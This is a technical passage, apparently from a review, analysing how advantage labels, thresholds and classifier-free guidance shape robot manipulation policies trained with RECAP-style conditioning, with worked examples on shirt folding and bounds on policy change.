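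A value function can also cause the wrong action to be labelled negative. In the espresso example, if the network doesn't detect the bad grasp of the portafilter, the value stays level during the grasp and falls only when the robot struggles to insert it. The grasp then doesn't get a negative label, but the insertion attempt does, even though it was sensible. A one-second lookahead can catch a mistake only if the value function predicts its consequences within a second of the mistake.

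The value function can also overfit in unfamiliar situations. RECAP retrains it on each new batch of attempts before labelling them, so the network has already seen every frame. But if only one attempt reached a particular tangle of sleeves, the network has only one outcome to learn from and may memorise it. If it did this for every successful attempt, it would predict −0.40 when 80 seconds remained and −0.395 a second later, and the advantage would be −0.005 − 0.395 + 0.40 = 0. Every action in those attempts would have an advantage of zero, however good or bad it was. The value function is useful because it averages over similar situations in different attempts, and overfitting prevents this.

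Amin and colleagues train the value function partly on images and text from the web to prevent overfitting. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), a study of humanoid robots for shops, keeps its image encoder frozen and trains only a small network on top, with 15 per cent of the data held out for validation. Training takes about an hour and a half. The small network has less capacity to memorise the data, but it depends on the frozen encoder having captured the relevant details.

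Inconsistent annotators also add noise. If one passes a loosely folded shirt and another fails it, the value function will learn to predict some risk of the penalty for such shirts. This has a limited effect on advantages computed with a one-second lookahead, because the predictions at the start and end of that second both include the risk, so it mostly cancels. Only actions in the last second of the attempt have the full penalty counted in their advantages. The whole-episode estimate is affected more, because one harsh verdict can give every action in an otherwise good fold a negative advantage.

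### Which limits of return conditioning remain

Advantage labels remove only some of the well-known limits of methods that condition on the return of a whole attempt. David Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed in *When Does Return-Conditioned Supervised Learning Work for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) that such methods find the best policy only under strong assumptions, namely that the environment is nearly deterministic and the data already contain attempts with the requested return. Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba focused on the first assumption in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). If the outcome depends on chance, asking for a high return makes the policy imitate whatever preceded the luckiest outcomes.

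Suppose the robot can open a crumpled shirt by flinging it or by smoothing it on the table. Flinging works one time in ten, and the robot then finishes in 60 seconds. Otherwise the shirt tangles and the robot takes 180 seconds, so flinging averages 168 seconds. If it smooths the shirt, it always finishes in 100 seconds. A policy conditioned on a 60-second finish will still fling every shirt, because no smoothed shirt was ever finished that fast.

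We can now label the same data with advantages. If the reference policy uses both methods equally, it averages 134 seconds, so smoothing has an advantage of +34, a lucky fling +74 and an unlucky one −46. With the cut-off at zero, every smoothing action gets a positive label but only the lucky tenth of flings do, so the conditioned policy smooths 91 per cent of shirts and averages 106 seconds. A cut-off of +50 would leave only the lucky flings with positive labels, and the policy would go back to flinging every shirt.

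Subtracting the value removes the luck that came before an action. Using the value function for everything after the first second averages out most of the later luck. The advantage still includes luck within that first second, which is when a fling succeeds or fails.

Advantage labels are better than return labels for stitching, which means combining the good parts of different attempts. Suppose the robot flattens the shirt well but ruins the fold in one attempt, and flattens it badly but folds it well in another. Neither attempt has a good return, so a policy conditioned on good returns has no complete example to follow. Advantage labels can mark the good half of each attempt as positive, and the policy can combine the two halves if the value function assigns a high value to a well-flattened shirt.

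Coverage remains a problem because the data contain no outcomes for untried actions. Even perfect labels describe an improvement on the reference policy, not the best possible policy.

### Testing the value function by training a policy on it

Amin and colleagues illustrate their value function with recordings in which its dips coincide with visible mistakes, but these don't show how much a better value function would improve the robot. Xia, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robo-ValueRL* by changing the value model and training a new policy on the resulting labels. Their VLA takes a text label much like RECAP's, but with three quality levels instead of two. An action's level depends on how much a predicted progress score, from 0 to 1, rises over a short window.

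One value model used only the current camera images. The other two also used past frames, 5 for one and 30 for the other, which can help when an arm hides the object or when two stages of a task look the same. In one task, the robot had to insert a chip into a slot with millimetre precision. In the other, it had to take blocks apart and sort them by colour.

| Past frames | Correct order of task stages | Sensitivity to errors | Chip insertion | Block disassembly |
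|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 35.2 | 28% | 44% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 41.1 | 46% | 60% |
| 30 | 95.1% | 35.8 | 30% | 42% |

The second column shows how often each model gave a stage of the task a higher value than the stage before it. All three models did this about equally well. They differed more in sensitivity, which is how far the value drops below its expected course during a known error. This suggests that a value function can follow the overall task well and still produce poor labels, because a label depends on small changes in value rather than the general trend.

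This evidence comes from only three models, though, and several other measures varied along with sensitivity. The success rates are all even numbers, which would fit 50 trials each. If so, the 18-point gap on chip insertion is about two standard errors, so it is probably real but could easily be much smaller or larger. It is also unclear why 30 frames would be little better than none.

Xia and colleagues also found that the best labelling rule depends on the task. A 20-frame window with the top 30 per cent of samples selected worked better for chip insertion, while a 60-frame window with the top 50 per cent worked better for block disassembly. After one round of further training on the robot's own attempts, the first rule led by 56 to 32 per cent on chip insertion, and the second led by 84 to 70 per cent on block disassembly. The rules differed in both window length and the share of samples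 selected, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Still, the results cast doubt on using a fixed one-second lookahead for every task.

Strict labels reduced errors during insertion, where the human demonstrations contained a lot of hesitation and retries, but they could increase failures in routine stages such as grasping. Plain imitation had the lowest rate of grasping errors because people rarely fail at grasping. Under strict labels, an ordinary, competent grasp may not raise the progress score enough to count as high quality, so the policy loses good examples of grasping.

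The same experiments bear on RECAP's practice of labelling every human correction positive, which *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* also adopts. Xia and colleagues compared their filtered training with DAgger, a standard method that adds human corrections to the training data without grading them. On chip insertion, the policy started at 46 per cent. After one round, DAgger lowered it to 20 per cent, whereas filtered training raised it to 56. Human operators typically needed two or three tries to insert a chip, so their corrections included many failed attempts. On block disassembly, DAgger reached 66 per cent and the strict filter 70.

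This suggests that assuming corrections are good is safer for tasks that operators find easy. It doesn't show that RECAP should grade its corrections, because DAgger and the filtered version differed in more than their labels. DAgger retrained the policy, while the filtered version froze it and trained a small network to adjust its actions. The conference version of RECAP acknowledges that operators cannot guarantee optimal behaviour, and leaves a more general treatment of corrections to future work.

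### Success labels and progress scores

The simplest alternative drops the value function and labels every action in a successful attempt positive. This can work when failures are common, but it has little effect when they are rare. If 95 per cent of actions are labelled positive, then by Bayes' rule, conditioning on that label can make any action at most 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 times as likely. In RECAP's ordinary laundry task, where the policy was already reliable but slow, success labels would have provided almost no useful information.

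Another option is to treat elapsed time as progress, so that a frame halfway through a successful demonstration counts as 50 per cent done. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *UR-VC* that this measure rises at the same rate throughout an episode, even while a slipping grasp puts wrinkles back into a shirt. Every action in the episode therefore gets the same advantage, as it would from a value function that had memorised the recordings.

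For each frame, their correction finds the most similar frame in each of the other episodes, ignores poor matches, and averages the times at which the remaining matches occurred. A good value function does this averaging implicitly. If a wrinkled shirt usually appears 30 per cent of the way through an episode, the correction lowers the score of a frame where the shirt is wrinkled again at 50 per cent. It discards matches more than 30 percentage points away in time, so no score can move further than that. In 150 episodes of cloth folding, 98 per cent of frames had a close match in another episode. After the correction, 13.4 per cent of frames had a clearly negative advantage, whereas none would have with uncorrected times.

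Zhao and colleagues then trained a VLA with the top fifth of frames labelled positive. It folded 142 of 180 garments correctly, against 131 for the same model trained without labels. The difference of 6 percentage points has a standard error of between 4 and 5, so it could be due to chance. The comparison also did not include a policy trained on uncorrected time labels, so it cannot show whether the correction itself helped.

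*D&A* (2026) trains a VLA with RECAP-style conditioning but uses a general vision-language model to provide the reward. It calculates the advantage by subtracting the average return of the entire dataset from each return, whereas RECAP subtracts a separate prediction for each situation. This avoids the errors of a learned value function but loses the main benefit of an advantage, because the label still favours attempts with an easy start, as return conditioning does.

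*DistAL* (2026) bases the reward on how closely each camera image resembles the VLA's original training data. An image unlike anything in that data suggests that something has gone wrong. This reward provides a signal at every step without human labels, and the paper reports better policies in simulation and on two real two-armed tasks, especially where success and failure look different. However, the reward could also penalize good behaviour that looks unfamiliar, such as a faster fold that no teacher demonstrated.

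### Preferences and Q-functions

Human preferences can cover qualities that completion time and success criteria don't capture, such as whether a fold is gentle or rough. In *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a user picks the best attempts from each batch, without scoring them or defining a reward, and the policy trains on the chosen attempts as its positive condition.

Picking the best few attempts also produces the kind of weights that the improvement theorem requires, because an attempt's chance of being picked never falls as its quality rises. If the user keeps the best two of five, an attempt better than 80 per cent of the policy's usual attempts will be kept 82 per cent of the time. The chance is 31 per cent for one better than half of them, and 3 per cent for one better than only 20 per cent. Rho and colleagues can therefore apply the argument behind CFGRL to whole attempts,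 with guidance strengthening the preference for better ones.

The drawback is that the label covers the whole attempt, including any mistakes the robot recovered from. Labelling also unfairly favours an attempt with an easy start over the rest of its batch. The simulated experiments used preferences for measurable things, such as speed or the height of the robot's path, so they are a weak test of how the method handles users who change their minds.

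An off-policy Q-function addresses the problem of luck more directly. It predicts the return of a particular action in a particular situation, so it can average over all the times the robot did something similar. In the flinging example, a RECAP label depends on how that one fling turned out, whereas an accurate Q-function would give every fling an advantage of −34, including the lucky ones. It can also estimate returns under a better policy than the one that made the recordings, so an action can get a high value for leading to a good situation even if the old policy usually failed from there.

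A Q-function can learn from its own predictions. Its training target is the next reward plus its estimate for the next situation, so it doesn't have to wait for the final outcome. An error in one estimate can then spread to others, and the estimates are least reliable for actions that are rare in the data. Amin and colleagues say that their Monte Carlo value function is less optimal than such a Q-function, but that they found the Monte Carlo approach simple and highly reliable. They leave the use of a Q-function to future work.

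*AWLS* (2026) offers some evidence that such a function can grade robot actions. It applies implicit Q-learning, which is designed to avoid evaluating actions outside the data, to four sets of demonstrations for a dexterous robot hand. Half of the demonstrations in each set had random noise added to their actions. In all four sets, the Q-function rated the clean actions higher, which gave them 2.1 to 2.6 times the training weight of the noisy ones. Under the study's weighting formula, those ratios correspond to an average advantage gap of about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

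AWLS weights its training examples by these advantages, whereas RECAP would turn them into labels. Added noise is also an easy kind of mistake to detect. A person who hesitates before a difficult insertion still moves smoothly, so a Q-function that can detect shaky movements may not detect the hesitation.

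## Setting the threshold and training the policy

RECAP gives the policy its advantage label as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The threshold determines which actions get the positive text, and therefore which ones the policy will favour when it runs.

### Where the label goes

Amin and colleagues insert the label between the two parts of the policy's output, after the text of the next sub-task and before the actions. When the network predicts the sub-task, the label has not yet appeared in the sequence, so it can affect only the motion. (An equation in their appendix makes the sub-task depend on the label too, but with this placement it cannot.)

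This placement protects the robot's plan from errors in the labels. If a few attempts skipped the flattening and still finished quickly, the policy could learn to skip it too if the label came earlier. But the placement also prevents the label from correcting a bad plan. If the robot tends to start folding while the shirt is still crumpled, the positive label can improve how it folds but not its decision to fold.

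*Learning from Fleet Experience* replaces the text label with three special tokens, for positive, negative and missing labels. The policy has to learn what these tokens mean from the robot data alone, whereas with text it starts from what the language model already associates with the word "positive".

### The training loss

During training, the network predicts each action chunk in two forms. One is a string of discrete tokens, which a language model can predict like words. The other is the continuous chunk from the action expert. Writing *I* for the label, *s* for the sub-task and *d* for the discrete tokens, the loss for the actions is

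$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(d \mid I, o, \ell, s) + \alpha_u \lVert v_\theta(a_u, u, I, o, \ell, s) - (a - z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The first term is the usual language-model loss, which is high when the network gives the recorded tokens a low probability. The second is the flow-matching loss, with the label added as an input and a weight $\alpha_u$ that depends on the noise level. In Amin and colleagues' derivation, this weight shrinks as $e^{-u/2}$, so a chunk that is almost pure noise counts about 1.6 times as much as one that is almost noise-free. The sub-task text has a separate loss that does not involve the label.

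This loss does not favour good actions over bad ones. In the joint-angle example from the first section, a demonstrated 0.6 and a noise value of −0.4 gave a halfway mixture of 0.1 and a correct output of 1.0. If another recording of the same situation has an action of 0.2 and a noise value of 0, its halfway mixture is also 0.1, but the correct output is 0.2. If the two are equally common, a network trained without labels learns to output the average of the two correct outputs, 0.6. If the first recording is labelled positive and the second negative, a network trained with labels can learn to output 1.0 for the positive label and 0.2 for the negative one.

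The two terms train different parts of the model because a stop-gradient prevents the action expert's loss from changing the rest of the network. The main network therefore learns to represent the label only through the discrete tokens, and the action expert must use that representation. If the tokens poorly capture a difference between good and bad actions, the label may be less useful to the expert. This is an inference from the architecture, and no published experiment has isolated the effect.

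### Dropping the label

RECAP omits the label from a random 30 per cent of training examples, so one network learns two policies. It imitates the positive actions when given a positive label, and imitates all actions when given no label, which makes the unlabelled case the reference policy. *Value as Memory* (2026), which also trains a policy with an optional two-valued label, calls the unlabelled case behaviour cloning, another name for imitation.

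Guidance at weights other than 0 and 1 needs both the labelled and unlabelled predictions. A robot that runs only at *w* = 1 doesn't need the unlabelled prediction, so the dropout mainly lets it use guidance later.

The dropout also replaces a setting that would otherwise need tuning. Amin and colleagues first write the objective as a sum of two losses, one without the label and one with it:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o,\ell) \;-\; \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a \mid I, o, \ell)$$

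α weights the labelled loss relative to the unlabelled loss. Dropping the label 30 per cent of the time has the same effect on average as setting α = 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3, but requires only one prediction per example, either with or without the label.

### Choosing how many actions to label positive

Amin and colleagues set a separate threshold for each task so that a chosen share of actions counts as positive. That share is about 30 per cent of the demonstration data in pre-training, and generally about 40 per cent of the robot's own attempts in each round of fine-tuning. For T-shirts and shorts, they raised the threshold until only about 10 per cent of the data was positive.

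The laundry task needed a stricter threshold because its demonstrations succeed but are slow. When almost every attempt succeeds, the label mostly separates fast actions from slow ones, and a looser threshold would include many actions that are barely faster than usual. Suppose the advantages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one second. The top 40 per cent of actions are then 0.97 seconds ahead of expectations on average, and the top 10 per cent are 1.75 seconds ahead. Some of this lead is luck, which the policy cannot reproduce. If luck accounts for half of the variance, the real gains are half as large.

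A strict threshold also makes gambles look better, as with the flung shirts, where a cut-off of +50 left only the lucky flings positive.

The threshold and the guidance weight both control how hard the training optimises. Frans and colleagues fixed the threshold at zero and adjusted the weight. Amin and colleagues found it easier to get good results by adjusting the threshold, partly because high weights can cause overly aggressive motions. However, each new threshold requires new labels and another training run, and the conference version of Amin and colleagues' paper reports that fine-tuning runs took roughly 200 hours on average on an H100 chip. That may be why the paper leaves a systematic study of the threshold to future work.

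### Two versions of the 30 per cent rule

The main text of the 2025 paper sets the pre-training threshold at the "30% percentile" of the values that the value function predicts for the task. The appendix instead chooses a threshold that gives about 30 per cent of the demonstration data a positive advantage, estimated from a random sample of 10,000 data points. The 2026 conference version keeps the main text's rule but words it as the 30th percentile of predicted values.

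These rules produce very different labels. Values run from −1 to 0, so their 30th percentile might be −0.6, while advantages cluster around zero. Almost every action's advantage would then exceed the threshold, and the label would be useless. If "values" is a mistake for "advantages", 70 per cent of the data would exceed the threshold.

The appendix is almost certainly correct. In it, the researchers explain how they calculated the threshold, and their explanation fits their statement that raising the threshold for T-shirts reduced the positive share to 10 per cent. *Learning from Fleet Experience* also uses the 70th percentile of advantages, which makes 30 per cent of actions positive. Anyone who reimplements RECAP from the main text alone could label more than twice as many actions positive as intended.

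### How far the threshold can move the policy

The share of positive labels limits how far plain conditioning can move the policy. Let *p* be the share of the data in a given situation that has a positive label. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid o, I{=}1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid o)} = \frac{p(I{=}1 \mid o, a)}{p} \le \frac{1}{p}$$

because no probability exceeds 1. If 10 per cent of the data is positive, conditioning can make an action at most ten times as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the conditioned policy's actions, so it cannot exceed the logarithm of the largest possible ratio:

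$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid o, I{=}1) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid o)\big) \le -\ln p$$

| Share labelled positive | Where RECAP uses it | Largest increase in an action's probability | Largest KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Fine-tuning, most tasks | 2.5 times | 0.92 |
| 30% | Pre-training | 3.3 times | 1.20 |
| 10% | T-shirts and shorts | 10 times | 2.30 |

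The policy reaches the bound only if each action is always labelled positive or always labelled negative. If luck also affects the label, the policy stays below the bound. In the earlier example with three grips, 43 per cent of the recordings were positive, which gives a bound of 0.84 nats. The conditioned policy moved only 0.18 nats, because even the sleeve grip was sometimes positive and the hem grip was sometimes negative.

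The bound applies to one decision at a time, at *w* = 1, and assumes the network has learned the conditioned distribution exactly. It also uses the share for that situation, whereas RECAP sets the share for a whole task. Suppose half of the T-shirt data shows a flat shirt, which everyone folds much the same way, and the other half shows a crumpled one, where some actions save a lot of time. A task-wide share of 10 per cent could consist of 1 per cent of the flat-shirt actions and 19 per cent of the crumpled-shirt actions. The bounds would then be 4.61 nats for the flat shirt and 1.66 nats for the crumpled one.

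The flat shirt has the looser bound even though there is less to gain there, and its few positive labels may be mostly luck. Averaged over all of the data, the two bounds come to 3.13 nats, well above the 2.30 nats calculated from the task-wide share. Because the logarithm is concave, uneven shares always make the average bound higher than the one calculated from the task-wide share.

Errors in the value function also change the share of positive labels. If it predicts too low a value for a particular tangle of sleeves, most actions taken there will do better than predicted and get positive labels. If 90 per cent of the labels there are positive, the bound is 0.11 nats, so the policy will handle that tangle almost exactly as before.

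### Human corrections

The threshold does not apply to human corrections. RECAP labels them all positive, regardless of their advantages, so that the policy learns from every one.

This assumes that whatever the operator does is worth copying, including any hesitation after taking over. But operators vary widely in skill. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, six people each tried to pack a phone 20 times by remote control, and they succeeded between 5 and 19 times. The weakest operator's corrections would get the same label as the best operator's.

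Forced labels also weaken the threshold. That study adapted RECAP with a threshold that 30 per cent of frames would pass, but labelled all interventions positive. For clothes folding, people controlled the robot in 68 per cent of the frames from an earlier round of corrections and 18 per cent of the newly collected ones. If the recordings were about equally long, 46 per cent of all frames came from people. The total positive share was then between 46 and 76 per cent, depending on how many of those frames would have passed the threshold anyway. If human frames would have passed as often as the others, the share was 62 per cent and the bound was 0.48 nats, rather than the 1.20 nats expected from a 30 per cent threshold. About three-quarters of the positive frames would then have come from people, so the policy would mostly imitate the operators when run with the positive label.

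The study also never drops the label from an intervention, so its unlabelled examples contain no human corrections and the unlabelled policy does not represent the whole dataset. This does not matter at *w* = 1, the weight used in the study's tests. At a higher weight, guidance would push the policy towards the operators' habits, whether or not those habits were better.

RECAP's T-shirt and shorts task avoids these problems because its new data contain no corrections. As the robot approached the operators' speed, they found it hard to improve on its actions.

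### Demonstrations in the first fine-tuning

The other exception is the first fine-tuning on a new task. After pre-training, Amin and colleagues fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the task with the label fixed to positive, which they found slightly better than using estimated labels. The pseudocode in the 2025 paper instead trains a value function at this step and uses its labels, but the pseudocode in the conference version also fixes the label to positive.

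When every label is positive, *p* is 1 and the bound is zero. This stage is ordinary imitation, meant to produce a policy good enough to collect useful data. It assumes that the demonstrations are worth copying as a whole. If they are slow, the first policy will be slow too, and if they all open the shirt the same way, the policy's attempts will include few alternatives for the value function to score.

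A constant label could also weaken the distinction between "positive" and "negative" that the network learned in pre-training, because nothing in this stage requires it to respond to them differently. RECAP limits the damage by starting each later round from the pre-trained network instead of the fine-tuned one. The demonstrations stay in the dataset, but in those rounds they are labeled by their estimated advantages, so a slow fold can now be labeled "negative".

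### Too few positive examples

A strict threshold can leave too little to imitate in rare situations. If a robot makes 300 attempts at folding a shirt, each lasting 100 seconds, labelling 10 per cent of the data positive gives 3,000 seconds of positive motion. But if a particular tangle appears in only three attempts, for ten seconds each time, perhaps three of those 30 seconds are positive. The network may memorise those three seconds or rely on what it learned from positive actions in other situations.

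The clearest evidence comes from Xia and colleagues' experiments, where strict labels could increase failures in routine stages such as grasping. *RePO-VLA* (2026), which presents a method for teaching robots to recover from mistakes, provides less direct evidence. It compares its method with an open-source reproduction of RECAP because the official code wasn't available when the paper was submitted. The RECAP data came from a policy's ordinary attempts, which included fewer severe failures than the *RePO-VLA* data, where researchers deliberately caused slips and displacements. A dataset with few severe failures has few recoveries to label, whatever the threshold. The paper cautions that the comparison doesn't show that either method is better overall.

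Measuring the loss on recordings held back from training can reveal this problem. If the label helps, the loss on positive actions should be lower with the label than without it. If the network has memorised a few positive examples, the label will raise the loss on new ones.

### A label that the network ignores

If the label makes no difference to the loss, the network is probably ignoring it, as Zhou and Levine found with policies that took an advantage as a number. The training objective gives the network only a weak reason to do otherwise. Knowing the label can reduce the average log-loss of an action chunk by at most the label's entropy, which measures how unpredictable it is:

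$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The label can reduce the log-loss by at most 0.67 nats when 40 per cent of labels are positive, 0.61 at 30 per cent and 0.33 at 10 per cent. A one-second chunk for two arms contains 700 numbers, so this reduction is tiny compared with everything else the network has to predict. A stricter threshold makes the reduction smaller but allows a larger change in behaviour. These figures are only approximate for the flow-matching loss, which approximates a log-loss, but the training curve could easily look normal even if the label has no effect on the policy's actions.

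A chess-playing robot shows a weak effect of this kind. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) reports a success rate of 30 per cent with the positive label, 26 per cent without a label and 24 per cent with the negative label. The rates are in the expected order, and the paper concludes that the policy uses the label. However, the paper's advantage-conditioned policies only matched plain imitation. The six-point gap is also hard to measure, because at these success rates it reaches two standard errors only with more than 400 attempts per condition.

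VLAs can learn to respond to a single added token. *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) grouped demonstrations by their style of movement and gave each group its own token. Plots of the robot hand's path showed clearly different regions of movement for different tokens. But those tokens stood for large differences between whole demonstrations, while an advantage label often has to capture a difference as small as a slightly better grip. Plotting the hand's path under positive and negative labels would be an easy way to check whether an advantage-conditioned policy responds to them.

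A weak response may also mean that there is little to learn from the labels. If all of the recorded folds are about equally good, positive and negative labels should produce similar behaviour. *χ0* (2026), a study of robot manipulation with limited resources, found that some improvements to the algorithm gave significant gains on low-quality data, but that these gains levelled off or vanished with high-quality demonstrations.

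### A label that tracks the source of the data

The label can also end up separating human actions from robot actions instead of good actions from bad ones. *STEAM* (2026) estimates advantages from the passage of time in robot recordings. The advantages of expert demonstrations cluster near +1, the top of the scale. In episodes with human corrections, the advantages are more spread out. They are lower while the robot works slowly by itself and higher just after a person takes over. A threshold between those levels would sort much of the data by who was in control.

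That is not necessarily an error, because people may be better at the task. *AWLS* supports this reading. Its Q-function was trained without labels showing which demonstrations contained added noise, but it rates a random clean action above a random noisy one 85 to 92 per cent of the time, so in this case differences in source matched differences in quality.

The problem is worse when the camera images reveal the source. Suppose people recorded their demonstrations in a bright laboratory and the robot collected its attempts in a dim shop. Almost every bright image then comes with a positive label and almost every dim one with a negative label. *LangForce* (2026) analyses the same problem for instructions that a VLA can guess from the scene. Applied to advantage labels, its inequality is

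$$\mathrm{I}(I; a \mid o) \le H(I \mid o)$$

The left side is how much information the label adds about the action once the observation is known, and the right side is how uncertain the label still is given that observation. If the label can be predicted from the image, both sides are close to zero and the network gains almost nothing from using the label. Worse, the positive label would hardly ever have appeared with a dim image in training, yet the robot would run with that combination in the shop.

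Labelling the same share of actions positive within each source would break the link between label and source, but the labels would then no longer reflect real differences in quality between people and the robot. Comparing actions within one source can show whether the label measures anything besides the source. For *AWLS*, reviewers marked every detour, hesitation and abrupt movement in 70 human demonstrations of inserting a tube. If the marked steps are as likely to get a positive label as the rest, the label does not reflect those mistakes.

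## Sampling with guidance and choosing its weight

A robot that runs with its advantage label set to positive uses a guidance weight of 1. Classifier-free guidance lets the same trained network use a higher weight without new labels or further training. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced the technique for image generators in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). Earlier systems steered a generator towards a class of image, such as dogs, by following the gradients of a separate image classifier. Ho and Salimans removed the classifier by training one network both with the class as an input and with a null token in its place. RECAP's label dropout similarly trains one policy both with and without the advantage label.

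### The sampling algorithm

The sampler begins with a chunk of Gaussian noise at *u* = 0 and finishes with a clean chunk at *u* = 1. At each step it runs the network twice on the same noisy chunk, once without a label and once with the positive label, and combines the two velocities. Leaving out the instruction and the sub-task, which both runs share, the formula is

$$v_w = (1-w)\,v_\theta(a_u,u,o,\varnothing) + w\,v_\theta(a_u,u,o,I{=}1)$$

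At each of *N* steps, the sampler adds $v_w/N$ to the chunk and raises *u* by 1/*N*. Frans and colleagues use 16 steps in their offline RL experiments.

In the joint-angle example, the recorded actions were 0.6 (positive) and 0.2 (negative). For a halfway mixture of 0.1, the network predicted a velocity of 0.6 without a label and 1.0 with the positive label. At *w* = 2, the combined velocity is −0.6 + 2.0 = 1.4. Half of the path remains, so a single step to the end would take the joint to 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.8, beyond both recorded actions. Smaller steps can correct this because the network predicts the velocity again after each one. Near the end, a noisy value close to 0.6 is very unlikely to have come from the recording at 0.2, so the predictions with and without the label both point to 0.6, and guidance has no difference to amplify. An accurate network therefore finishes at 0.6, but an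 inaccurate one may not.

Adding velocities amounts to multiplying probabilities, because each velocity contains the slope of a log-probability. If $p_u$ is the density of noisy chunks at stage *u*, the ideal velocity is

$$v(a_u,u) = \frac{a_u + (1-u)\,\nabla \log p_u(a_u)}{u}$$

The weights 1 − *w* and *w* sum to one, so the combination leaves the first term unchanged and mixes only the slopes. When the chunk has no noise, the mixed slope is that of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid o)^{1-w}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid o, I{=}1)^{w}$, the guided policy that the improvement theorem covers. In this section, "the intended policy" means this guided policy.

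Papers use different conventions for the guidance weight. *ACG* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of guidance for VLAs, uses λ for *w* − 1, so λ = 0 for plain conditioning.

### What it costs and which outputs it reaches

Each guided step needs two runs of the network. Park and colleagues cut the total computation for their own form of guidance to about 1.5 times that of ordinary sampling by reusing the layers that both runs share. RECAP could probably save even more, judging by the order of its inputs. The images, instruction and sub-task all come before the label, so the robot could process them once and run only the label and the action expert twice.

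Guidance sharpens only the continuous motion. Amin and colleagues point out that a high weight would not affect the autoregressive part of their model, which outputs one token at a time. That part chooses each token using predicted probabilities, so it has no velocity to adjust. The sub-task text also comes before the label, so it has no labelled version to combine with an unlabelled one.

The discrete action tokens follow the label, and a sampler could in principle combine their probabilities in a similar way. This would not change how the robot moves, because the action expert generates the motion without receiving those tokens. The threshold has a broader effect because it changes the labels before training. This affects how the main network predicts the discrete tokens and, in turn, the representation that the action expert uses.

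### A one-dimensional example

Let the action be a single number, such as how fast the robot pulls a sleeve, measured in standard deviations from the average pull. The reference policy is then a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the conditioned policy has mean 1 and variance 0.5, so positive pulls are faster and more alike. Multiplying the powers of the two densities gives another normal distribution:

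$$\text{mean} = \frac{2w}{1+w}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{1+w}$$

Weights of 1, 2 and 3 give means of 1, 1.33 and 1.5, at KL divergences of 0.60, 1.10 and 1.44 nats from the reference policy. The mean never passes 2, however high the weight, because the ratio of the two densities peaks at a pull of 2 and a higher weight concentrates the policy there. This ratio is proportional to the chance of a positive label. Its peak value is 3.84, and it cannot exceed 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of positive labels, so *p* can be at most 26 per cent.

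Small changes to the conditioned policy remove this limit. If its variance is 1, the same as the reference policy's, the mean equals *w* and the divergence is *w*²/2, or 4.5 nats at *w* = 3. If its variance is 1.25, the mean is 0.8*w*/(1 − 0.2*w*), which is 2.67 at *w* = 2, 6 at *w* = 3 and 16 at *w* = 4. From *w* = 5 onwards, the formula does not define a valid distribution because the density would grow towards the extremes.

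No real label could produce either of these cases exactly, since both require a density ratio that grows without limit. A network can still learn something close to them, because its training data include few very fast pulls and so give little evidence of where the positive label stops becoming more likely. The sampler also runs without error when the intended policy doesn't exist. With a conditioned variance of 1.25 and *w* = 5, it returns pulls that average about 6.8 standard deviations above normal.

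### Why the sampler misses its target

Even with perfect predictions, guided sampling does not draw from the intended policy. The sampler combines the labelled and unlabelled predictions at every noise level, which gives a different result from combining the clean distributions first and then adding noise.

The sleeve example shows the difference at *w* = 2. Halfway through sampling, the noisy reference actions have mean 0 and variance 0.5, and the noisy positive actions have mean 0.5 and variance 0.375. Combining them gives a distribution with mean 0.80 and variance 0.30. The intended policy, mixed with the same amount of noise, has mean 0.67 and variance 0.33, so the sampler is following slopes that lead too far.

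The errors add up over the steps. Solving the sampler's equation for this example, with exact velocities and very small steps, gives these results:

| Weight *w* | Intended mean | Sampled mean | Intended variance | Sampled variance | Intended KL (nats) | Sampled KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.62 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.64 |
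| 3 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.44 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.22 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1.68 | 3.38 |

At *w* = 3 the sampled policy is as far from the reference as the intended policy would be at a weight of about 13. At *w* = 4 its average pull is faster than 2, the speed most likely to get a positive label. The intended policy's average never exceeds that speed. The overshoot can also help, because if a pull of 2 always gets a positive label, 94 per cent of the sampled actions at *w* = 3 are labelled positive, compared with 81 per cent for the intended policy. The gap between the sampled and intended policies depends on the distributions and disappears when the two variances are equal.

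Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) prove in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that two standard samplers, DDPM and DDIM, do not produce the intended distribution with guidance. DDPM adds fresh noise at every step, while DDIM, like CFGRL's sampler, adds none. Guidance affects DDPM and DDIM differently, so a weight that works well with one sampler may be wrong for another.

In their account, guided DDPM instead alternates between two steps in the limit of small step sizes, an ordinary denoising step towards the plain conditioned distribution and a sharpening step. The sharpening step is a small random move that favours regions where a powered-up version of the distribution has high density.

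### The missing term

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Analytic Energy-Guided Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work out what a sampler would need to add at each noise level to be exact. They use action values instead of labels, but the same argument applies to an advantage label. The sampler should add the slope of the first expression below, whereas classifier-free guidance adds the slope of the second:

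$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[\,p(I{=}1 \mid o,a)^w \mid a_u\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad w \log \mathbb{E}\left[\,p(I{=}1 \mid o,a) \mid a_u\right]$$

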